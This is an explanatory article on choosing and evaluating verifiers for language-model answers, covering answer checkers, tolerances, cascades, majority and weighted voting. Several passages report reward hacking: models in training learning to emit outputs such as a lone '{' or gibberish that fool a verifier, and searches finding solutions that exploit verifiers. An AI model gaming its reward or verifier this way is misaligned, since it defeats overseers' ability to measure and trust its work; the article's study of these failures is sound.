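# Choosing a verifier for discrete answers from language models

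## What a verifier does in a sampling pipeline

A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a language model's answer is right. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Others are language models that read a question and a proposed solution and return a verdict or a score. Developers need verifiers because a language model can give both good and bad answers to the same question. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) compare a verifier to a teacher who marks many students' solutions to the same problem and keeps the best one.

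A verifier's task is clearest when the answer is discrete, meaning that it belongs to a countable set and someone can mark it right or wrong. Examples include the letter C on a multiple-choice exam, the label "spam" on an e-mail, and the integer 18 at the end of a word problem. Fractions are also discrete but harder to check, because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number, yet a program that compares characters will treat them as three different answers. An essay is not a discrete answer, because nobody could list all the right essays.

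### One question, several candidates

Suppose a bag holds 6 red marbles and 10 blue ones. What fraction of the marbles is red? The right answer is 3/8.

The pipeline sends this question N times (say, 6) to the generator, the language model that produces the answers. The generator picks its words partly at random, so the six responses can reason differently, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. According to Xiao and Zhu, a higher temperature improves the odds that at least one response contains the right reasoning, but it can lower the average quality.

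Next, a program extracts the final answer from each response. A response together with its extracted answer is a candidate. Here the extracted answers might be 3/8, 0.375, 6/16, 3/5 and 3/5 (the last two from responses that divided red by blue), while the sixth response broke off before it reached an answer. The extraction method can change the results considerably. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". This can fail when the generator departs from that format, as generators often do. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, reports that looking for the answer in three different ways instead of one sometimes raised the same models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

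Then the verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. Suppose it accepts 3/8 and 0.375, rejects 6/16 because the fraction is not in lowest terms, and accepts one of the two responses that end in 3/5 because the reasoning reads well. A verifier that reads the whole response can give different verdicts on the same final answer. If a verifier scores candidates with a probability of being right, its calibration also matters, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right.

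The pipeline now has to pick one answer. Three candidates passed and one of them is wrong, so a random pick among the accepted ones is right two times in three. Best-of-N, which draws N candidates and returns the one the verifier scores highest, fails here if the accepted 3/5 response has the top score. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and needs no separate verifier. If the vote compares raw text, 3/5 wins with two votes, because 3/8, 0.375 and 6/16 get one each. If a program counts those three as the same number, the right answer wins by three to two.

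If the verifier had rejected all six, the pipeline could have abstained, returning no answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), which derives the success probabilities of such pipelines, counts an abstention as a failure. But someone who can pass the question to a human expert may well prefer an abstention to a wrong answer.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a person marks 1,000 answers against an answer key and finds 400 right and 600 wrong. A verifier checks the same answers without seeing the marks. It accepts 360 of the right answers (90%) and 120 of the wrong ones (20%). Of the 480 answers it accepts, 75% are right.

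| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-accept rate (also recall, or true positive rate) | Share of right answers the verifier accepts | 360 of 400, or 90% |
| False-accept rate (also false positive rate) | Share of wrong answers the verifier accepts | 120 of 600, or 20% |
| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are right | 360 of 480, or 75% |
| Verdict rate | Share of inputs on which the verifier returns any verdict, as opposed to crashing or timing out | 1,000 of 1,000, or 100% |
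| Coverage | Probability that at least one of N candidates is right | 92% for N = 5 |
| Selected accuracy | Probability that the one answer the pipeline returns is right | 72% for N = 5 |

Coverage and selected accuracy involve several candidates per question, so the figures above rest on an extra assumption that every candidate has the same 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. All five are then wrong with probability $0.6^5$, about 8%, which leaves 92% coverage. For selected accuracy, the pipeline is assumed to pick at random among the accepted candidates. The verifier accepts each candidate with probability 0.48, so it accepts at least one of five with probability $1 - 0.52^5$, or 96%. An accepted candidate is right 75% of the time, so selected accuracy is 75% of 96%, or 72%.

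A single unchecked answer would be right 40% of the time, so the pipeline is a large improvement. But for about one question in five, the candidates included a right answer and the pipeline failed to return it.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which greatly reduces coverage. Iyengar's example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

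Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the same verifier checks 1,000 answers of which only 100 are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 75% to 33%, although its error rates are unchanged. Precision measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones.

Coverage and selected accuracy can drift far apart, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found. They drew up to 10,000 samples per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the selection method that gained most, out of majority voting and learned scoring models, went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Almost every problem had a right answer somewhere in the pile and the methods could not find it, an early sign of the ceiling that verifier errors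 put on selected accuracy. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" more loosely than the table does, for how often a method can identify the right samples in a collection.)

### Three jobs for one program

People use the word "verifier" for programs that do three rather different jobs.

A verifier can grade answers, select among them at deployment, or reward a model in training. In grading, as in benchmarks, it compares each candidate with a recorded correct answer, called the reference answer. At deployment, a user's question has no reference answer, so the verifier must select using only the question and the candidates. The system can keep logged selections, which are records of what it chose and whether the choice later proved right, and its developers can use them to train a better verifier. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict on each answer becomes a number, and the training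 procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

Trained verifiers for school mathematics date from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On test problems they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. In early 2022 Wang and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with a vote among the sampled answers. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.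 In 2024 *Tulu 3* introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that gives a fixed reward (10 in that case) when an answer matches the known one and zero otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training methods, describes that stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a model trained on automatically checked answers, plus a small set of formatting rules, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the approach now underpins most open reasoning models.

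It would be convenient if one good verifier could do all three jobs. There are several reasons to doubt it.

A grader compares each answer with a reference answer, so however accurate it is, it can't be used when the reference is missing. Majority vote needs no reference, but it gives no useful information about a single answer.

A verifier must also compare candidates for the same question, which a test on answers pooled from many questions does not measure. Suppose a verifier can only tell easy questions from hard ones, so it gives high scores to all candidates for easy questions and low scores to all candidates for hard ones. It looks accurate on the pooled answers because most answers to easy questions are right, but it can only guess when choosing among six candidates for one question. Real verifiers have a mild form of this problem. On a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found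 that a verifier scored a right candidate above a wrong one 79% of the time with all tasks pooled and 75% of the time within a task, where chance is 50%.

A large N also makes selection harder, because drawing more candidates raises the chance that a wrong one will get a very high score from the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved with up to 400 candidates per problem and got worse after that. They explained the decline by saying that the search had started to find solutions that fool the verifier. A test with only a handful of candidates per question might never include such a solution.

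When a verifier wrongly accepts an answer, a benchmark score is slightly off, but the same mistake in training makes that kind of answer more common, and the error can compound. If the verifier happens to favour a surface feature that doesn't affect correctness, such as length, format or tone, the model may learn to produce it. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason, having seen models exploit them in large training runs.

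The best direct evidence that a verifier can improve as a grader and still be a poor source of reward in training comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned an open model of 1.5 billion parameters to judge mathematical answers against a reference. On hard cases that a rule-based checker had failed to accept, its true-accept rate rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used it, behind the rule-based checker, to reward a 7-billion-parameter model in training. After about 450 iterations the rewards rose sharply, but a separate check of the answers by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement and later a steep fall. The model in training had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish.

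The model trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6% over six mathematics benchmarks at its best point, before the collapse. Training with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier gave 57.3%, even though it was the worse grader. The rule-based checker alone gave 55.0%. These differences are modest and come from single training runs with small models, so they are weak evidence. The collapse is harder to dismiss, and there was no sign of it in the verifier's grading scores.

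## Checking an answer against a known correct one

When a reference answer exists, the verifier, often called an answer checker, only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference. A typical checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form, for example without spaces), and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Each step can cause the checker to reject a right answer, and some common shortcuts cause it to accept wrong ones.

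### Extracting the answer

Suppose the marble question has four options: (A) 3/5, (B) 3/8, (C) 5/8 and (D) 1/2. One response begins "A bag holds 16 marbles" and ends "so the fraction is 3/8". A program that takes the first standalone capital letter returns option A, and one that looks for a letter after "The answer is" returns nothing. The response is right, but it gives the option's text instead of its letter, so the program needs the list of options to turn 3/8 into B. If the developers shuffle the options between runs, the program also needs the order from that run.

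Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran a proof-checking pipeline on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In its strongest configuration, the pipeline certified 105 answers. Fixed rules could map 72 of them to an option letter, and comparing letters gave the same verdict as the study's main grader on all 72. The other 33 were free-form answers that the rules could not map. A checker that counts such answers as wrong will underrate the generator, so it is better to record them as unresolved and pass them to a slower method.

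For mathematics, developers usually ask the generator to put its final answer in a box, using a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. This makes the answer easy to extract, but a correct answer outside the box counts as missing. The boxed answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, had experts label about 4,000 science and mathematics responses. The experts marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different final answer. That rule seems sensible for users who read only the last line, but a tutor grading the working might choose differently, so the checker's documentation should record which rule was chosen.

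### Normalising it

Normalisation is meant to remove differences between the model's answer and the correct one that don't matter. A program might delete spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, or replace one LaTeX command for a fraction with another that prints the same thing. But most of these rules remove something that matters for some other question.

Some checkers delete units before comparing an answer with the reference. This works when the reference is 18.8°, the answer is 18.8, and the question asked for degrees. It fails on an example from Huang and colleagues, "3 hours" and "180 minutes", where the checker compares 3 with 180 and rejects a right answer. It would also accept "3 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Percent signs cause a similar problem, because 50% equals 0.5 but someone asked "what percentage?" may well answer 50.

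Converting answers to lower case is harmless for option letters, but in chemistry it removes the difference between Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide). Commas can also be ambiguous. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) list "3,14" as a regional way of writing 3.14, but it could equally mean the two solutions 3 and 14.

### Testing for equivalence

The simplest test compares characters. A numeric test computes both values and accepts the answer if they are close enough. A symbolic test uses a computer algebra program, such as the Python library SymPy, to check whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. It can match $(1-p^2)/3$ with $(-p^2+1)/3$, which a character comparison would reject.

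However, many equivalent answers are not pairs of algebraic expressions. Xu and colleagues sorted the correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and the largest group involved ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" and "any odd number of participants". Formatting differences were the second largest group. Differences in notation were third, such as the interval $(-\infty, -5)$ and the inequality $k < -5$.

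Sometimes the checker also needs the question. The order of two numbers matters if the question asks for the coordinates of a point, but not if it asks for the solutions of an equation. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 45° because the reference was $\pi/4$. The question asked for an angle, so both answers were correct, but a program can't determine that from "45" and "$\pi/4$" alone.

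A symbolic test can also be too lenient. If the task is to factor $x^2 - 1$, the response "$x^2 - 1$" passes because it is algebraically equal to the reference $(x-1)(x+1)$, even though it isn't factored. Questions that require a particular form need a separate check for that form.

### An audit of four checkers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined how often these failures occur in software that people use. Xin started from a figure published by the company Hugging Face, which reported that one evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers. Hugging Face blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin wanted to know which kinds of answer the program rejected.

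The method needs no human labels. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote each one in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites is certainly wrong. Other rewrites made the answer incorrect, for example by adding one to it, so any acceptance was certainly a mistake. For a third group, such as answers still in their box, the right verdict depends on what the checker is for. In total there were 43 kinds of rewrite and 307,420 verdicts.

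The audit covered Math-Verify, a widely used library, in two settings; a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project; and a three-stage program that tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then a symbolic one. The table gives the results for the rewrites that keep the meaning.

| Checker | Rewrites | Accepted | Verdict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
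| Three-stage program | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

The number of rewrites differs because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. This favours the string normaliser, which skips sets and unreduced fractions and would have failed on all of them. With all 31,266 rewrites counted for every checker, the acceptance rates are about 87%, 87%, 80% and 42%. Without the synthetic answers, the normaliser also drops to 87.8%, slightly behind the three-stage program at 88.3%, so it isn't clear that the normaliser is the best of the four. The choice of checker, or even of a setting, can clearly change a benchmark score a lot. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

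The three-stage program never rejected a right answer, but on 12.7% of the rewrites it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict. About half of those failures involved unreduced fractions. A developer can send the failures to a second checker, but only if the program reports them separately from rejections.

Whitespace and punctuation, not difficult mathematics, accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code when it was followed by a full stop or a line break. A few lines of code to clean up answers before the comparison would fix most of these failures.

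The 93.0% needs careful reading because half of all the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, so a large share of the failures was bound to fall in that group. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the rewrites in that group and 37.5% of those involving sets, so sets are just as fragile, but there were far fewer of them. Real generators also won't produce the rewrites in Xin's proportions, so the audit shows where checkers break but not how many points a given model loses.

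Acceptance rates varied even more in the cases that depend on the checker's purpose. For answers still inside `\boxed{}`, acceptance was 75.1% in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, 8.0% in its plain-expression setting and zero for the string normaliser. When the answer followed "The answer is", no checker with a reported figure accepted more than half. A string normaliser isn't required to extract boxed answers, but someone who uses one without an extraction step will get a score near zero and may blame the generator.

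### Off by one, above ten thousand

The audit found one kind of false acceptance that is easy to work out by hand. The three-stage program uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It accepts a candidate $x$ for a reference $r$ if

$$|x - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|.$$

The allowed difference is 0.9 for $r = 9{,}000$, so 9,001 fails, but it is exactly 1 for $r = 10{,}000$, so 10,001 passes. For $r = 250{,}000$ it is 25, so all 51 integers from 249,975 to 250,025 pass, though only one is correct. For 2/3 it is about 0.00007, so the numeric test rejects 0.667, which most teachers would accept.

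Xin's results match the arithmetic. The program accepted all 206 off-by-one answers where the reference was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 where it was smaller. The other three checkers rejected all of them. The program accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that average doesn't describe any actual group of questions. The bug would be serious on counting problems with large answers, but nobody would notice it on grade-school problems with small ones. The fix is to compare integers exactly and use tolerances only for decimals, set by the rounding the question asks for.

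### How many right answers do rules reject?

Apart from bugs of that sort, rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on a 32-billion-parameter open reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used labels from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision was at least 99% in nearly every case. The true-accept rate ranged from 78%, for a checker that mostly matches strings on the hardest dataset, to 95%.

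On general science questions, the same three checkers had true-accept rates of only 35%, 47% and 58%. The rates also fell as the generator became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more complex questions, whose answers are harder for rules to match. If that's right, a checker that worked well with one generator may reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

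Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, then had two language models re-judge the 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of these answers (38.5%) to be correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections, not of all right answers. The million or so responses must have included many more right answers that the checker accepted. If it accepted 700,000 right answers (a figure assumed for illustration), the 87,000 it rejected would be about 11% of all right answers. That is in line with Huang and colleagues' results, and with a test on MATH problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

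Some of the 87,000 also depend on how closely answers must match. For instance, Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as a match for 1.27%, but a physics examiner might not.

### Using a language model to compare

A language model can read the question, the reference and the answer together, so it can recognise that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" mean the same thing. Two unrelated benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, measure how well models do this.

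*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 questions with one right and one wrong response. There are 250 questions for each of four answer types, and at least two people checked each response's label. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for Math-Verify and three language models.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Options | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
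| Math-Verify | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 |

A program that rejected every response would score 50% here, because half the responses are wrong. Math-Verify scored 19.4% on options and 8.6% on short text, so rejecting correct answers can't be its only problem. Either it also accepted many wrong answers, or the scoring counted missing verdicts as errors. The second explanation seems more likely because the library was written to parse mathematics. Either way, these scores are a reason not to use Math-Verify on option letters, but they are a poor measure of how well simple letter matching could work.

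The language models did well, including one with only 4 billion parameters. Below that size, accuracy fell quickly, to 81% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 44% for one with 1 billion, which is worse than guessing at random. Even the good models did worse on some types of answers. GPT-4o scored 78% on equations and 87% on answers with several numbers, where models often treated a different order as an error. Removing the reference answer lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%.

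Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best score was 72.6%, while a program that rejected every response would get 70.9%, since 709 were wrong. The set leaves out the easy cases by design, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But when good verifiers disagree about an answer, adding another of similar quality doesn't help much.

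Some developers train a model specifically for the comparison. xVerify is a family of such models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, that return a verdict without writing out any reasoning. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology at university or competition level, the largest xVerify model judged 91% of responses correctly. It reached 96% in chemistry but 83% in mathematics, where the four xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of the right answers. A general model, Qwen3-14B, matched the best overall accuracy when it could reason first. When output was limited to eight tokens (word fragments), the reasoning models returned no valid verdicts.

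The individual true-accept rates in this benchmark are less reliable than the broad pattern. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92% of correct math answers with the eight-token limit and 48% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, though its accuracy hardly changed. The model gives its verdict directly, so it shouldn't need the extra tokens.

xVerify looks better in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where the 3-billion-parameter version accepted 93% to 99% of right answers with a precision of about 99%. The questions there were more ordinary, with shorter answers. At the other extreme, Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, worse than the rule-based checker in both respects. "Use a language model" is thus not a specification. The result depends on the model, the prompt and the questions.

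### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

Rules rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones, so one option is to run the rule first and use a model to check only the answers it rejects. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for this purpose. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and returns "True" or "False". Because it writes one word, and only for rejected answers, it added only 6% to the computation needed for a training run.

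Huang and colleagues tested a similar cascade, which runs Math-Verify first and then the 3-billion-parameter xVerify. On their hardest mathematics dataset, the true-accept rate rose from 88% to 96%, and precision stayed at 99%.

The effect of a cascade is simple to calculate. Let $t_r$ and $f_r$ be the rule's true-accept and false-accept rates, and let $t_m$ and $f_m$ be the model's rates on the answers that the rule has rejected. The combined rates are

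$$t = t_r + (1 - t_r)\,t_m, \qquad f = f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_m.$$

Using a model to check the answers a rule rejects can only increase the number of right and wrong answers accepted. Suppose the rule accepts 88% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the model then accepts 70% of the remaining right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. For comparison, the results of Huang and colleagues on their hardest dataset imply that xVerify accepts roughly 1.5% of wrong answers and a general model with 1.5 billion parameters accepts roughly 7%. With 400 right answers and 600 wrong ones, the cascade accepts 386 right and 30 wrong, for a precision of 93%. With 100 right and 900 wrong, it accepts 96 right and 45 wrong, for a precision of 68%. The rule alone would have had perfect precision in both cases. A cascade is therefore a good choice when most answers are right but can be a bad one on hard questions.

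A cascade of this kind also cannot correct some errors. If the rule accepts 10,001 for 10,000, the answer never reaches the model. If the extraction step picks the wrong number, the model compares the wrong number; TinyV, for example, relies on the same boxed answers as the rule that runs before it. A model that compares answers with a reference is unlikely to catch an error in the reference, and some models accept empty or patterned answers.

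### What a match does not show

Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 10% of all questions. It scores 70%, and about 14% of its right answers (10 of every 70) are guesses. No checker can detect these guesses, because their letters match the correct answers.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of a weaker model's correct answers. On four-option questions, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 40%, so half of its correct answers are luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that knows 60% scores 80%, and a quarter of its correct answers are luck. Open integer questions are much safer, since a random guess is almost never right.

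One way to reduce the problem is to ask each question twice, with the options in a different order, and count only questions answered correctly both times. If the guesses are independent, a guessed answer has a 1/16 chance of being counted, and the share of lucky answers in the first example falls from 14% to 4%. In practice a model may pick the same option both times for some superficial reason, so the improvement will be smaller.

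A matching answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Of the 105 GPQA answers that Gupta and colleagues' pipeline certified, 87.6% matched the key. External language models audited the accompanying proofs without seeing the key and accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of them, depending on how the study combined their verdicts. The auditor with complete results rejected 25 proofs whose answers matched the key.

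The true number of faulty proofs is uncertain because no human checked them, the auditors saw a shortened version, and other auditors built on open models accepted about 90% of the same proofs. Still, if matching answers are used as examples of good reasoning, they will probably include some bad reasoning.

### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers contain mistakes too. In their re-check, Xu and colleagues found three questions with a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad training data. Of these, 16.4% were right but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed.

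Wrong references matter more as generators improve. Suppose 3% of the references in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and wrong answers never match them. If a generator is right half the time, the checker rejects its 500 wrong answers and also 15 right ones, so bad references cause only about 3% of the rejections. If the generator is right 97% of the time, the checker rejects 30 wrong answers and 29 right ones, so bad references cause nearly half of the rejections.

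The rejected answers from a strong generator are therefore worth reading by hand, and there are few enough to make this feasible. With a larger set, one can start with questions on which several different generators agree on an answer that differs from the reference. A person still has to make the final decision, since models can share a mistake.

### Choosing by type of answer

For multiple-choice questions, a short program is usually enough to check the answer. It should map each option's letter and text to the same identifier and require an exact match. If a question has several right options, the program should compare the set of chosen options with the set of right ones. A language model is useful as a checker only for responses that the program can't map to an option. Guessing is a harder problem, and a better checker can't solve it because a lucky guess is still a correct answer.

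For integers, the program should remove thousands separators and stray punctuation, then compare exactly. Decimals need a tolerance based on the precision the question asks for. If answers carry units, the program should convert them rather than delete them, because deleting them leads it to accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

A cascade is worthwhile when the answers are expressions. A symbolic checker handles most cases, and a small model that sees the question can recover correct answers the checker misses, such as intervals, angles and unusual notation. Among the models measured here, xVerify's 3-billion-parameter version has the best record as the second stage. If most answers in a set are wrong, the loss of precision from adding a model may outweigh the gain, in which case the symbolic checker alone is safer.

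A language model is usually the only practical way to check short text answers, and the reference should preferably list acceptable variants. Even a strong model makes mistakes. GPT-4o scored 85% when checking answers that required it to compare meanings. Developers can sometimes avoid needing a language model by rewriting the question so that the answer is a number. Multiple-choice questions are also easy to check, but they make lucky guesses more likely.

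## Judging an answer when the correct one is unknown

Discrete answers are easier to verify even when there is no reference answer, because a program can group the responses that end in the same answer. The system then chooses among a handful of answers instead of a hundred responses.

| Method | What goes in | Score | Extra work for N candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers only | Number of candidates with that answer | Almost none |
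| Option probabilities | Question and options, often with the reasoning | Probability of the option letter | None, or a short pass |
| Trained classifier | Question and one candidate | Predicted probability of being right | N passes, no text to write |
| Reasoning verifier | Question and one or two candidates | Rating at the end of a written check | A written check per candidate or pair |
| Pairwise judge | Question and two candidates | Share of comparisons won | Up to N(N−1)/2 comparisons |
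| Joint verifier | Question and all candidates | Predicted probability for each | One pass over the whole group |
| Ensemble of m verifiers | Question and one candidate | Combined probability | m × N passes |

### Majority vote

Voting selects the right answer if that answer gets more votes than any other, even if it gets less than half of them. Suppose a generator picks the right option on a four-option question 30% of the time. If it picks the three wrong options 25%, 25% and 20% of the time, a vote among enough candidates is almost always right. But if it picks one wrong option 40% of the time, accuracy on that question falls from 30% with one candidate towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

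Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of 198 GPQA questions. Compared with taking one sample, voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses in advance and confirmed them on 151 held-out questions.

Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the losses are mostly small and some of the gains are large. Imagine ten questions. On six of them the generator is right 15% of the time and prefers some wrong answer, so voting costs 15 points each. On the other four it is right 60% of the time, so voting gains 40 points each. Voting hurts on most of the questions, yet average accuracy rises from 33% to 40%. A system that must treat all questions alike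 should therefore still vote in a case like this, although the benefit can vanish. On the 151 held-out questions, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting. (Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results say less.)

Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first few samples to limit voting to questions where it helps. The method returned the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, and voted with all 64 otherwise. For Qwen, this used 40 samples per question on average and scored 36.8%, so it saved computation without improving accuracy. Agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Where at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on questions where its samples were more divided.

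Stronger models make fewer errors, but voting can't remove the ones they repeat. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model gave consistent answers across at least 80% of rewordings of the question.

### Reading probabilities off the option letters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After the words "The answer is", a program can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and divide each by their sum. If they are 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens share the rest, option A's result is 0.67. This costs nothing extra if the generator's provider returns the probabilities, though many providers return only the top few.

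The difficulty is that the model usually writes its reasoning first, and by the time it reaches the letter, that text has all but settled the choice. Bahuguna measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen letter and the next best one. Among samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one, so the model was extremely confident in those answers too.

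Across questions, the gap exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to one) for 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). The letter probabilities could therefore help a little in deciding which questions to send to a human, but they gave no detectable help in choosing among candidates for one question. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Bahuguna didn't test more elaborate rules, such as combining the gap with agreement.

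Confidence averaged over the whole response mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because a typical response had about 600 tokens and only one of them was the answer. A developer can instead ask a separate model for the probability of each option, or train one on recorded outcomes.

### A classifier trained on marked solutions

A classifier requires questions with known answers only during training. The method goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a verifier to predict whether a sampled solution had reached the right final answer. They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes through the training problems, because after that its solutions became less varied and would have given the verifier fewer kinds of mistake to learn from. They then trained the verifier for a single pass over the labelled solutions. It predicted correctness after every token, which worked better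 in the end than one prediction per solution, perhaps because it made the verifier rely more on the reasoning and less on memorised answers.

The classifier writes no text, so scoring each candidate takes one pass through the model. It can also be smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics and doesn't check the solution thoroughly. On small training sets, the verifier didn't help.

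Lucky guesses also get into the training labels, so a classifier trained on four-option questions will see many bad solutions labelled as good.

### Adding up the scores for each answer

Best-of-N uses only the highest score. Discrete answers allow another rule, weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer:

$$W(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} s_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. Majority vote is the special case in which every score is 1.

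Take the marble question again, whose right answer is 3/8, with five candidates and two hypothetical verifiers.

| Candidate | Final answer | Score from verifier A | Score from verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Majority vote returns 3/5, by three votes to two. With verifier A, the highest-scoring candidate is also 3/5, but weighted voting returns 3/8, by 1.15 to 1.05. With verifier B, the highest-scoring candidate is 3/8, but weighted voting returns 3/5, by 1.00 to 0.90. Weighted voting protects against a single inflated score, but it can also let many mediocre candidates with the same answer outvote a good one.

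The sums also depend on details that don't affect which answer scores highest. If the program treats 0.375 and 3/8 as different answers, weighted voting with verifier A returns 3/5. Adding 0.5 to each of verifier A's scores has the same effect, because it moves the rule closer to a plain vote. Scores should therefore be probabilities, or at least positive numbers on a sensible scale, before anyone adds them.

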